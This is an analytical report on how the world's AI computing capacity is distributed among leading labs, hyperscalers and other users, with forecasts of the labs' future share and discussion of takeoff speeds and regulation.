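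It is unclear how many of its TPUs Anthropic will own. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Broadcom planned to deliver about 1 GW of them in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips. These would provide about 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025. However, Cape Fear Advisors describes a financing company that bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic receives most of its TPUs this way, it will own few of them.

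OpenAI's Stargate sites are even easier to mistake for its own property. Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing equipment for the site in Abilene, Texas, and the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own at least part of the site. Epoch AI knows of no ownership stake held by OpenAI. The Stargate joint venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 seemed largely defunct by early 2026.

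OpenAI is reportedly spending $30 billion on its planned 3.2 GW campus in Georgia, which could bring it closer to owning its chips. But 3.2 GW could run about 1.5 million GB200s, which would cost $60 billion to $75 billion at $40,000 to $50,000 each, including the rest of the rack. Unless the $30 billion is only a first stage, another company will probably have to pay for most of the chips.

OpenAI may gain more independence by choosing its chips than by owning buildings. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 26 GW of OpenAI contracts: 10 GW for Nvidia systems, 6 GW for AMD chips and 10 GW for a custom chip made with Broadcom. Having three suppliers would help OpenAI negotiate prices, whoever owns the finished hardware. Most of this capacity had not yet been built in July 2026.

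Anthropic's capital spending was $482 million in half a year, a tiny fraction of the $91.4 billion that Google's parent spent in 2025. Klein (2026) writes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that "the labs are becoming hyperscalers", which may be true of their plans.

### What the other chips do

The five labs used about 6.15 million of the 16 million H100e probably running at the end of 2025. Nobody has published a full breakdown of the other 9.85 million, but several parts of it have at least a rough size:

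| Use at the end of 2025 | H100e | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| The five labs | 6.15 million | 38% |
| All uses in China | about 1.6 million | 10% |
| Meta's ranking of posts and ads | about 0.8 million | 5% |
| Google's internal uses outside DeepMind | about 0.7 million | 5% |
| OpenAI models run by Microsoft | up to 0.4 million | up to 3% |
| Tesla | 0.12 million | 1% |
| Everything else | 6.1–6.6 million | 38–41% |

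Ranking systems are the largest single use whose size is reasonably clear. Many now use large transformers, the same kind of neural network as a chatbot. Meta and Google earn most of their money from ads, so even a small improvement in ranking can pay for a lot of chips. If most of Google's other internal compute also goes to ranking, the two companies together use about 1.5 million H100e for it, almost as much as OpenAI uses for everything. Each company's estimate depends on how much of its compute goes to its AI lab (DeepMind or Meta's lab), which is uncertain, so either estimate could easily be off by a third.

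Chinese companies use their chips for chatbots, ranking systems and cloud services, but there is no estimate of how much goes to each. They also rent compute from foreign clouds. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, rents from Oracle, for example, and that compute would fall under "everything else".

Unusually, Tesla published its figure, telling investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Its cars mostly run the finished driving software on their own chips, which aren't counted in the world total.

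About half of "everything else" probably belongs to Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. If 80 percent of their 6.9 million H100e was running, that was about 5.5 million. Subtracting all of OpenAI's compute and Anthropic's Trainium chips leaves roughly 3.2 million, including the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. This estimate is rough because OpenAI also rents from CoreWeave and Anthropic rents other chips from Amazon.

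Those 3.2 million H100e serve thousands of cloud customers as well as Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI work. There is no published estimate of how much compute either company's in-house lab uses. Epoch AI presumes that both labs use much less than DeepMind or Meta's lab, because their models appear less advanced. That is weak evidence, since a lab with plenty of chips can still make poor models.

The labs' row already includes some of the computing power that Google Cloud rents to customers. Google rented out roughly 1.1 million H100e, if Epoch AI's split is right, and Anthropic used a good part of this. Anthropic's share isn't public, so the amount left for other customers is unknown.

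Much of the remaining compute belongs to smaller cloud companies. CoreWeave, the largest, had about 780,000 H100e running, but it rents to OpenAI, Microsoft and other large customers, so counting its fleet separately would count many chips twice. Governments outside the US support "sovereign AI" projects to build up their own AI industries. Sales to these projects made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, which would be roughly 1.3 million H100e. Most of the projects are owned by companies, many of them cloud providers, so the figure doesn't show who uses the chips.

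Smaller labs and research centers each have very little compute by comparison. The French lab Mistral had a cluster of 13,800 GB300 chips running by July 2026, or about 35,000 H100 equivalents. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has 23,536 Nvidia chips, whose computing power equals about 0.15 percent of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025.

Many companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download, and all the big clouds offer them, but no one has estimated how many chips they use. There are also no estimates for image and video generation, biology or robotics. Some of that work takes place inside the five labs, so an estimate for video models, for example, would overlap with the first row of the table.

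Lists of known data centers can't fill this gap because most AI chips are in places that no public list describes. Air Street Press tracks about 461,000 Hopper chips in named clusters, while Nvidia had shipped 4 million by October 2025. It finds about 100,000 chips running in the newer Grace-Blackwell systems, while Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwells of all kinds by then.

The 16 million excludes chips waiting to be installed, which were probably about a fifth of all the AI compute sold. CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and only 8 percent of them were waiting to be installed. The sales total doesn't include the $21 billion of inventory that Nvidia held.

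No one knows how many installed chips sit idle. In its check on CoreWeave's revenue, Epoch AI assumed that customers rent 80 percent of the company's chips at any time, and calculated $4.93 billion for 2025, close to the actual $5.1 billion. But Epoch AI also assumed the rental prices, so higher prices and more idle chips would match the actual revenue equally well. A rented chip can also sit idle if the customer has no work for it.

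## Whether the leading labs' share will grow

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Their future share depends on how fast their compute grows compared with the world's:

future share = present share × (lab growth ÷ world growth)^years

In an example from Epoch AI, the top two labs together start with 20 percent of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year, while the world's total, which includes theirs, triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year, doubling to 40 percent in about 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln (4/3)) and reaching 80 percent in about 4.8 years.

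Small changes in the rates make a big difference. Starting from 18 percent at the end of 2025, the formula gives these dates:

| Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years until the labs have half | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 3.6 | Mid-2029 |
| 3× | 2× | 2.5 | Mid-2028 |
| 4× | 2.6× | 2.4 | Spring 2028 |
| 3× | 2.6× | 7.1 | Early 2033 |

The last two rows use recent figures from Epoch AI. The world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Spending is only a rough guide to compute, but the date differs by almost five years depending on which lab's rate is used.

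The formula must fail as the share gets close to 100 percent. In Epoch AI's example it gives the two labs 112 percent of the world's compute after six years. The trouble starts earlier, because the labs can't take more new chips than the world makes:

labs' share of new compute = share at the start of the year × (lab growth − 1) ÷ (world growth − 1)

If the world's computing power triples each year, labs with 20 percent of it need 30 percent of the year's new compute to quadruple their own. Once they have two-thirds of the total, they need all the new compute. Beyond that share, they can keep quadrupling only by taking over chips that others already use or by getting the whole industry to build faster.

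### The AI 2027 forecast

The April 2025 compute forecast from AI 2027 projects that the world's compute will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share 1.5-fold a year, so the company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. The world's stock rises from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Over the same period, the leader's share rises from about 5 percent to between 15 and 20 percent, or 15 to 20 million H100e. The forecast uses OpenAI as the leader for illustration.

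The 2.25 comes from chips getting 1.35 times more efficient each year and factories making 1.65 times as many. AI 2027 expected production to be limited by advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and by high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that AI processors need. It assumed that capacity for both would double each year but that newer designs would be 1.2 times harder to make, which leaves production growing about 1.65 times a year.

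More than a year and a half later, most of the forecast looks good:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.7 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 16 million running |
| World stock, September 2026 | about 33 million H100e, by interpolation | about 42 million sold, 33 million running |
| Leader's compute, end of 2024 | 460,000 H100e | about 385,000 |
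| Leader's share, around the end of 2025 | 9% | 8.7% of chips sold, 10.9% of those running |
| Leader's compute spending, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Leader's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | about $50 billion planned |
| Leader's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | about $36 billion expected by OpenAI |
| World spending on AI data centers, 2026 | $600 billion | nearly $1 trillion |

AI 2027's forecast of the world total was close partly because two errors canceled out. It started from a stock of computing power that was too high, then assumed growth that was too slow. It predicted that the stock would grow 2.1-fold in 2025, but chip sales imply that it tripled. Packaging and memory evidently limited production less than AI 2027 assumed.

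The forecast's nearly exact match on 2025 spending is also partly luck. Another of its tables gives $12.5 billion for that year and $30 billion for 2026, both well below OpenAI's actual or planned spending. The revenue row also changes if Anthropic counts as the leader, since its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion was already an annual rate of $68 billion.

OpenAI's share of all chips sold rose from 5.7 to 8.7 percent in 2025, matching the 1.5-fold increase in the forecast. Its share of running chips rose only 1.3-fold. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of the year was 1.74 million H100 equivalents, close to the 1.6 million that would make up 9 percent of the forecast's world stock.

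OpenAI is probably a little behind the forecast in AI 2027, which predicted that the leading lab would have 14 percent of the world's compute between April 2026 and March 2027. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to finish 2026 with more than 5.2 million H100 equivalents. If chip sales keep growing at their recent pace and chips take three months to install, about 42 million H100 equivalents will be running worldwide by then, and OpenAI will have 12 percent of them or slightly more.

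The forecast was less accurate about how the other labs would get their compute. It predicted that xAI would grow from 2 to 12 percent of the world total by the end of 2027 and use all its chips itself, that Google would give 90 percent of its AI compute to DeepMind, and that the five labs together would have 65 percent of the world total. But in 2026 SpaceX rented out Colossus 1, and Google sold more of its TPUs to Anthropic. These deals help Anthropic catch up with OpenAI, but they add much less to the five labs' combined share, because part of the compute would otherwise have gone to SpaceXAI or DeepMind.

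### Patel's forecast for 2028

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, makes a more aggressive forecast in an August 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He expects the two labs to control most of the world's usable computing power toward the end of 2028 if current trends continue.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested simple rates, with each lab tripling its capacity every year while the world's capacity doubles. At those rates, the two labs' combined share would grow from 18 percent to half in about two and a half years, by mid-2028. If everyone else's compute doubled each year, rather than the world total, it would take 3.7 years.

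Those growth rates are higher than Dylan Patel's own figures imply. For the labs' compute to triple each year while the world's doubles, the labs would need 37 percent of the world's new compute in 2026, 55 percent in 2027 and 82 percent in 2028. Patel estimates their share of new compute at about 30 percent in 2026 and 40 to 50 percent in 2027. He expects the world to add 30 GW of AI capacity in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and roughly 70 GW in 2028.

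Turning his figures into shares of the total requires two more assumptions: that running compute grows from 16 to 42 million H100e in 2026, as chip sales suggest, and that each new gigawatt does a third more computing than one added the year before.

| Year | World's new compute (H100e) | Two labs' part of it | Two labs' share of the total at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 26 million | 30% | 26% |
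| 2027 | 58 million | 45% | 37% |
| 2028, if their part rises slightly | 108 million | 50% | 44% |
| 2028, if their part keeps rising | 108 million | 62% | 50% |

So to reach half by the end of 2028, the labs would need about three-fifths of that year's new compute. Patel stresses that new chips do far more per watt than old ones, which favors whoever bought most recently. But even if each year's new gigawatt did twice as much as the previous year's, the labs would still need 56 percent of the new compute in 2028.

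Patel also has doubts about the high end. Tripling their compute every year would give the two labs about 100 GW between them by the end of 2028. He thinks they would have to take 70 to 80 percent of new compute to get there, and he calls it a very aggressive goal.

The labs' known targets are also well below his path. His percentages imply that OpenAI and Anthropic will have about 35 GW between them at the end of 2027. OpenAI has told investors to expect a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts by then. Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example, which would mean OpenAI's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold in 2024 and 2025. The highest published projection for Anthropic is 9.5 GW. Together the two would have 21.5 GW, and reducing the 37 percent share in proportion gives about 23 percent.

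Some of this gap could be real growth since the older targets were set. OpenAI set its target in the spring, and both labs have signed large deals since. Patel says he bases his 2027 figure on contracts the labs have already signed, and he counts the chips Amazon uses to sell Claude as Anthropic's. But signed capacity often arrives late. Even his 2026 figure is right only if each lab ends the year with around 6 GW. If each ended with 5 GW, they would have taken 22 percent of the new capacity instead of 30 percent.

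### Why the labs can outbid other users

The best argument for a growing share is that OpenAI and Anthropic earn more from a chip than most other customers do. Patel puts the usual cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year. With about 1,100 H100e per megawatt, $12.5 million a year comes to $1.30 per H100e-hour, which fits the rental prices seen elsewhere. He says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. It can therefore pay far more than the usual price and still make money, as it did when it rented from SpaceX.

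The leading labs' revenue is growing fast enough to pay for much more computing power. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) finds that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in a single quarter. Very few technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue have doubled it in a year.

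A shortage of compute should also help the highest bidder. An informal analysis in Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips could serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Axios found in April that record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

This advantage depends on the labs having better models than everyone else and being free to sell them. Patel worries that safety reviews and regulation will delay the best models, which would stall revenue per megawatt and leave the labs unable to outbid others. One of his examples in August was Astra, which OpenAI was holding back. OpenAI released it in September, so that delay was short.

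Open-weight models also limit the labs' share of compute. Patel says that at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, almost anyone can rent a rack of chips and cover the cost by selling access to a downloaded model, such as Kimi from the Chinese lab Moonshot. These sellers will bid for chips as long as prices stay near that level. To take 70 percent of the world's compute, the labs might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt.

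This can work even if the open models aren't as good as Claude or GPT and don't come from huge labs. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Patel estimates that the leading Chinese labs, apart from ByteDance's, have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each.

The way builders finance data centers protects labs from some of the upward pressure on prices. Most cloud companies need a signed customer contract before lenders will fund a site, so they sell capacity in advance at a price that covers their costs plus a normal margin. Patel expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. A lab that can sign a large, credible contract early can therefore grow without paying SpaceX's prices.

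### Whether the owners will rent it out

Much of the world's compute belongs to companies that have their own uses for it. Patel himself asks whether Google, Meta and Amazon would be willing to sell as much as the labs would need. These companies may well refuse to rent out their compute, even at a high price, if they think their own models or ads will eventually earn more.

Meta and SpaceX build data centers without a customer lined up, so they have the most freedom to wait before deciding whether to use the chips themselves or take a high offer. SpaceX could become a very large supplier this way. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) reports that Musk aims to add 6 to 8 GW in 2027, and possibly more than 10. At $50 billion per gigawatt, adding 6 to 10 GW would cost $300 billion to $500 billion.

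Six to eight GW would be 12 to 16 percent of the capacity Patel expects the world to add that year. Musk's targets for xAI have slipped before, though. It is also unclear how much OpenAI and Anthropic would get. Patel expects SpaceX to lease them quite a bit of the capacity, while Eliahou Ontiveros and his coauthors, who also write for SemiAnalysis, expect Microsoft to be the largest customer. Microsoft could use that capacity to run the labs' models, but it might also need it for its cloud customers and its own models.

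China's chips are mostly out of the American labs' reach. Patel estimates that China accounts for under 10 percent of the computing capacity the world is now adding, but that this could rise sharply from 2028 as its own factories expand. If China's share of the world's total grows, the largest share the American labs could hold will shrink.

### Limits on the world's supply

Shortages of chips, power or land would slow both the labs and everyone else, so their effect on the labs' share is hard to predict. The share would rise faster if growth in the world's computing power fell from 2.6-fold to twofold a year while the labs still received the computing power they had contracted for. It would rise more slowly if the delays mostly affected projects built for the labs.

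Memory and advanced chips are the main physical limits. Dwarkesh Patel recalled from an earlier interview that 1 GW of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) of the most advanced processors and 170,000 wafers of memory. In that interview, Patel was much more worried about a memory shortage than about finding enough power in the United States.

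Toward 2030, chip production may be limited by the supply of machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, using mirrors from Carl Zeiss, and each one costs around $400 million. Patel expects that the supply chain can make about 100 a year by 2030. Making many more could be profitable, given what AI companies earn from the chips, but he thinks suppliers that far from the final customer react slowly. Zeiss accepted the target of 100 only during 2026.

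In Europe 2031, a scenario that builds on AI 2027's compute forecast, these machines slow the growth of the world's AI capacity from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031. Capacity would rise from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW. The machines in use by 2031 could in theory support more than twice as much, but other industries need them too, and memory and packaging also limit output. If the world's capacity grew 1.25-fold a year, even a lab that only doubled its compute each year would gain share very quickly, so the labs' own growth would soon have to slow too.

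Money could run short before chips do. Hyperscalers have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and AI investment worldwide is already near $1 trillion a year. Once the labs use most of the world's compute, quadrupling their compute each year would require the world to quadruple its purchases too. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to roughly triple annually, from $1 trillion to more than $9 trillion in two years.

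Companies are already borrowing to keep up. Patel's firm projects about $11 trillion of capital spending from 2024 to 2029, roughly $5 trillion of it funded by debt. He expects this borrowing to raise interest rates for everyone, including the builders. But large contracts make a sudden stop in spending in 2027 less likely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites a Financial Times finding that six hyperscalers have nearly $1.5 trillion in purchase commitments, much of it for AI, and about as much in leases.

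Construction delays seem to have had only a small effect on the 2026 total, although individual projects still run late. After news reports that companies had canceled half of the US data centers planned for the year, SemiAnalysis checked its site-by-site forecast for North America. Over six months, its year-end figure had changed by about 1 percent for the hyperscalers' own sites and by less than 5 percent for buildings they rent. This is good evidence against a collapse, though SemiAnalysis sells this data and has an interest in defending it.

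Local opposition to data centers is a bigger threat to growth in later years. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes scattered protests growing into a bipartisan national movement, and candidates backing away from projects their own leaders had courted. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* reports that New York and many local communities have passed moratoriums, and warns that more of them would slow construction.

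A moratorium on new sites usually has little effect on a data center that is already half built, so it should reduce capacity only slightly in 2026 and most of 2027. It could matter a great deal in 2028, when the labs would have to take more than half of a much larger supply for Patel's forecast to hold.

### The evidence from 2026

Worldwide quarterly sales of AI computing power are still growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

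The labs' spending on compute has grown somewhat faster than the world's supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together paid about $23 billion for compute in 2025 and should pay about $78 billion in 2026, or 3.4 times as much. The average amount of compute running worldwide will be about 2.9 times as large in 2026 as in 2025. If compute prices stayed constant, the two labs' average share of the world's total would rise by about a sixth.

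Prices changed, however, and an average increase of 16 percent would cancel that gain. Market rents rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Anthropic paid SpaceX much more than the market rate. But most of OpenAI's compute is on long contracts, and newer chips usually cost less per H100e, so the labs' average price probably rose much less than market rents, if it rose at all.

Capacity figures point to a somewhat larger gain. If OpenAI ends 2026 with 5.2 million H100e and Anthropic reaches 5 GW, or about 5.5 million, the two will have 26 percent of the 42 million running, up from 18 percent a year earlier. If delays hold Anthropic to 3.5 million, they will have 21 percent, a smaller rise than in 2025, when their share grew from about 13 percent to 18.

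The forces for growth are therefore stronger, but a majority by the end of 2028 still looks less likely than not. The labs' share of new compute would have to rise from between 22 and 30 percent in 2026 to about 60 percent in 2028, just as the sums of money and the political resistance grow much larger. The combined share of all five labs is harder to project because there are no comparable 2026 estimates for DeepMind or Meta's lab. SpaceXAI had about 4 percent of the world's running compute in mid-2026, the same as at the end of 2025, even though its parent's data centers had more than doubled in size.

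The first real test of Patel's forecast will come in 2027. If OpenAI and Anthropic get 45 percent of the compute added that year, they will have well over a third of the world's total by year-end, but if they only meet the targets published so far, their share will stay near a quarter.

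## What the size of the share means for AI progress and for control of AI

A lab with a small share of the world's AI compute can have a lot of room to grow quickly. OpenAI had about 11 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, so in principle it could have increased its compute ninefold by outbidding other users for existing chips.

### How much room a lab really has

As long as the top labs have room to raise their share of the world's compute, their own compute can grow much faster than the chip industry. But Epoch AI warns that they can't simply take the rest. Long-term cloud contracts tie up much of it, and a lab may find it very expensive to keep raising its share.

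Ninefold growth would mean taking every running AI chip from everyone else. The rough breakdown of who uses the world's compute gives more realistic limits:

| What OpenAI takes over | OpenAI's total (H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| All the AI compute running at the end of 2025 | 16 million | 9.2× |
| Everything except compute used by the other leading labs, China, Tesla, and Google's and Meta's other internal work | 8.4 million | 4.8× |
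| Half of what it takes over in the second row | 5.1 million | 2.9× |

The last row is a guess at the effect of long contracts. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 alone, so even the second row equals only about a year of growth at that pace. A lab that wants a larger share will mostly have to get it from new chips, because fewer customers have already claimed them.

Money would also limit a takeover. In the second row, OpenAI rents another 6.6 million H100e. That would cost $75 billion a year at $1.30 an hour for each, or about $190 billion at the roughly $3.30 that Anthropic seems to have paid SpaceX. OpenAI expected only about $36 billion of revenue in 2026.

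A lab can take over an existing data center quickly if the owner is willing. Colossus 1 added about a quarter to Anthropic's end-2025 compute within months, whereas Anthropic usually buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. But few owners have a site that large to spare.

For a lab that rents compute, differences between chip types are probably a smaller obstacle than the chips' locations. Nvidia's chips make up about two-thirds of the AI compute sold, so a lab whose software runs on them could use most of what it rented. Chips scattered across many buildings are poorly suited to one large training run, but a lab could use them to answer users' requests and save its best-connected clusters for training.

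### Room inside the lab

A lab can also do a much larger training run without renting anything. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 4 percent of the computing that OpenAI's end-2025 fleet could do in a year. A run that used the whole fleet for a year would be about 23 times as large, and one that used all the world's AI chips for a year would be about 210 times as large. No lab would stop all its other work for a year, but it could shift some of its fleet from that work to a larger run.

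This kind of room is central to a model of AI progress by Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. It multiplies four quantities:

effective compute in the largest training run = quality of algorithms × operations per dollar × world spending on compute × fraction of the world's compute used for that run

Davidson estimated in 2023 that the fraction could still rise 1,000- to 10,000-fold, and that by 2030 it could rise only another 10- to 100-fold. Astra leaves room for a 210-fold rise, which is between those ranges. He expected the fraction to grow about threefold a year once companies recognized AI's economic potential, although the 72 percent growth rate he gives works out to about twofold.

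In the simple version of the model, effective compute grows about fivefold a year while the fraction is rising, then about 2.5-fold a year once the fraction reaches its limit. Both rates exclude any help from AI with the research.

So far, training compute has grown because companies built far more chips than Davidson expected. He expected world spending on compute to double about every three years, but the hyperscalers' capital spending has been doubling about every 16 months. As far as outsiders can tell, companies didn't put a larger share of their chips into a single run. Judging by the largest runs with public estimates, the fraction fell from about 0.75 percent for Grok 4 to 0.36 percent for Astra. A lab could therefore still make a sudden jump in training compute by raising that fraction, if it decides the cost is worth it.

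### What happens when the room runs out

Once the top labs use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI expects this to slow their growth within a few years unless chip production speeds up dramatically, and paying for that would require much faster economic growth.

Even if spending stopped growing, the world's total compute would still grow, because companies would keep adding chips and the chips would keep improving. Epoch AI doesn't claim that AI progress would stop. If sales keep growing at their recent pace, chip designers will have sold roughly 53 million H100e by the end of 2026, including about 33 million that year. If spending then stays at its 2026 level and chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the total would rise 1.8-fold in 2027, 1.6-fold in 2028 and 1.5-fold in 2029, ignoring retirements. Growth would be much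 slower than the recent 2.6-fold a year, but the world would still have about four times as much compute after three years.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) try to estimate how much a slowdown in compute would slow AI progress. They use a measure from the research organization METR called the time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

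Their argument has three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.
2. Better algorithms come from experiments, so if the compute for experiments grows more slowly, algorithms improve more slowly too.
3. Compute and the time horizon have both grown at steady rates. If training and experiments each keep a constant part of the R&D compute, the growth rate of the time horizon must be proportional to the growth rate of that compute.

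Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon. In this model, a slowdown leaves the lab with less compute for training and also means it discovers fewer ways to use that compute well.

Whitfill and colleagues test part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share algorithms but differ in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line with the same slope for every group explains about 91 percent of the remaining variation in time horizon, or 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model was trained. The gains seem to level off slightly for the largest models. They don't consider the test decisive because it covers only two families.

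Under OpenAI's spending plans as reported in September 2025, growth slows from about 2028. With those plans as input, the model projects that AI able to do one-month tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the old trend implies. The delays are even longer if the gains from compute level off.

OpenAI's plans have grown since then. Its July 2026 presentation implies about $806 billion of spending over the four years after 2026. To reach that total, spending would have to grow about 65 percent a year from $50 billion in 2026. With chips getting 30 percent more cost-effective each year, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.1-fold a year and double every 11 months. In the paper's data for OpenAI, R&D compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the time horizon would also double about every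 11 months instead of every seven, which is a real slowdown but still fast progress.

The weakest assumption is that compute, not research labor, limits the discovery of better algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues also try a version that includes human researchers, in which halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent. But that version assumes that the research staff grows only 1.6-fold a year. If AI does more of the research, the supply of research labor could grow much faster, and progress could continue quickly after compute growth slows.

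### Whether one lab can pull far ahead

People have long debated whether one lab could leave everyone else behind. Such a lead might seem impossible when others hold 89 percent of the world's compute.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest, first in a series of blog posts in 2008 and then in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). He thought a single project would build an AI able to improve itself, which would start as "a brain in a box in a basement" and within weeks or even hours become far smarter than anything else.

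Hanson thought this was possible but unlikely. In his view, progress comes from thousands of small insights spread across a large community, so a small group rarely gets far ahead. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team introduced the computer mouse in 1968 and set out to build tools for building better tools. The team never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

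Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved only a small part of his team's work, because most of the thinking still happened in human brains. He said an AI that improved its own thinking would gain much more from each improvement. But he accepted that a project can't get far ahead of others if most of its progress comes from outside. Kaj Sotala's summary in the book gives the example of a team that creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses. Making that team 50 percent more productive speeds up that progress by just 0.5 percent.

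The same arithmetic shows which share of compute matters for OpenAI, assuming that everyone contributes progress in proportion to their compute:

| Where OpenAI's progress comes from | OpenAI's own part | Gain from a 50 percent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| All users of AI compute | 11% | 5.5% |
| The five leading labs | 28% | 14% |
| OpenAI alone | 100% | 50% |

The first row is the least realistic, because a chip that ranks advertisements does little for a rival's research. Which of the other two is more realistic depends on how much the labs learn from one another. Hanson listed several things that keep competitors close together, including leaks, shared standards, dependence on common suppliers and part-ownership of each other. Much of this applies today. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and supply its compute, and several labs use the same Nvidia chips.

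AI researcher Paul Christiano also expects a more gradual transition. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. He expects the world economy to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. On this view, many companies see the value of AI early and buy compute for it, so the eventual leader faces strong rivals. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that competition among governments and large companies would then decide the outcome more than any one actor would.

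However, the leaders may not stay close together even if the transition is gradual. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argues that a company could keep its ideas secret and hold a decisive lead for a few years. During the Industrial Revolution, rivals had decades to copy ideas from a whole economy, but an AI company's rivals might have only months or a few years to copy its methods. The main difficulty is that OpenAI and Anthropic need revenue from their best models to pay for compute, so a lab that hides its best work for long may fall behind in chips.

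A lab with better methods can make up for having less compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make each unit of compute about 3.5 times as effective every year. OpenAI had about 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, so at that rate Anthropic could have made up the difference by being just under four months ahead in methods. The estimate is very uncertain, and its 95 percent interval implies a lead of about one to seven months. OpenAI would need to be about 20 months ahead to match the rest of the world's compute.

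Nobody could direct all the rest of the world's chips at one project, so that comparison overstates the rest of the world's strength. It is more useful to compare a lab with the largest fleets that one organization could redirect. Google had about 3.4 million H100e running, twice as many as OpenAI, and could give DeepMind a much larger share by taking chips from advertising and cloud customers. China's 1.6 million were divided among many companies, but AI 2027 predicts that China will move toward a single national AI effort. A leading lab could therefore lose its lead in compute even if no new chips were made.

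The absolute amount of compute may matter more than the share if AI can do AI research. In AI 2027's scenario, the leading company at the end of 2027 uses 6 percent of its own compute, or about 1 percent of the world's, to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The scenario relies on large improvements in algorithms. But if a lab did reach that point, it would lose very little speed because others owned most of the world's chips, unless some of those owners had similar models.

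A lab's lead is more dangerous if AI advances quickly. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* notes that a faster transition leaves less time for progress to spread, so fewer organizations take part and one is more likely to gain overwhelming power. The remaining room for larger training runs makes a fast transition more plausible. In the simple version of Davidson's model, AI could go from being ready to perform a fifth of all cognitive tasks to all of them in two to three years, if that takes only a hundredfold increase in effective compute. His best guess is that it takes a ten-thousandfold increase.

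The small share is good evidence against a lab outproducing the rest of the world with chips alone, but much weaker evidence about whether a lab could take the lead through better methods. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025 but was earning more by the third quarter of 2026, so even among the leading labs, having the most chips didn't determine which was ahead.

### What rules at each level would cover

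Governments can regulate AI through the labs, the owners of the chips or the companies that make them. Each approach covers a different part of the world's compute:

| Target of the rule | Approximate coverage |
|---|---|
| The largest known training run | 0.2 to 0.5% of a year's AI computing |
| The five leading labs | 38% of running AI compute |
| The five largest American owners | 66 to 71% of AI compute sold |
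| Nvidia and Google as chip designers | 88% of sales in late 2025 |
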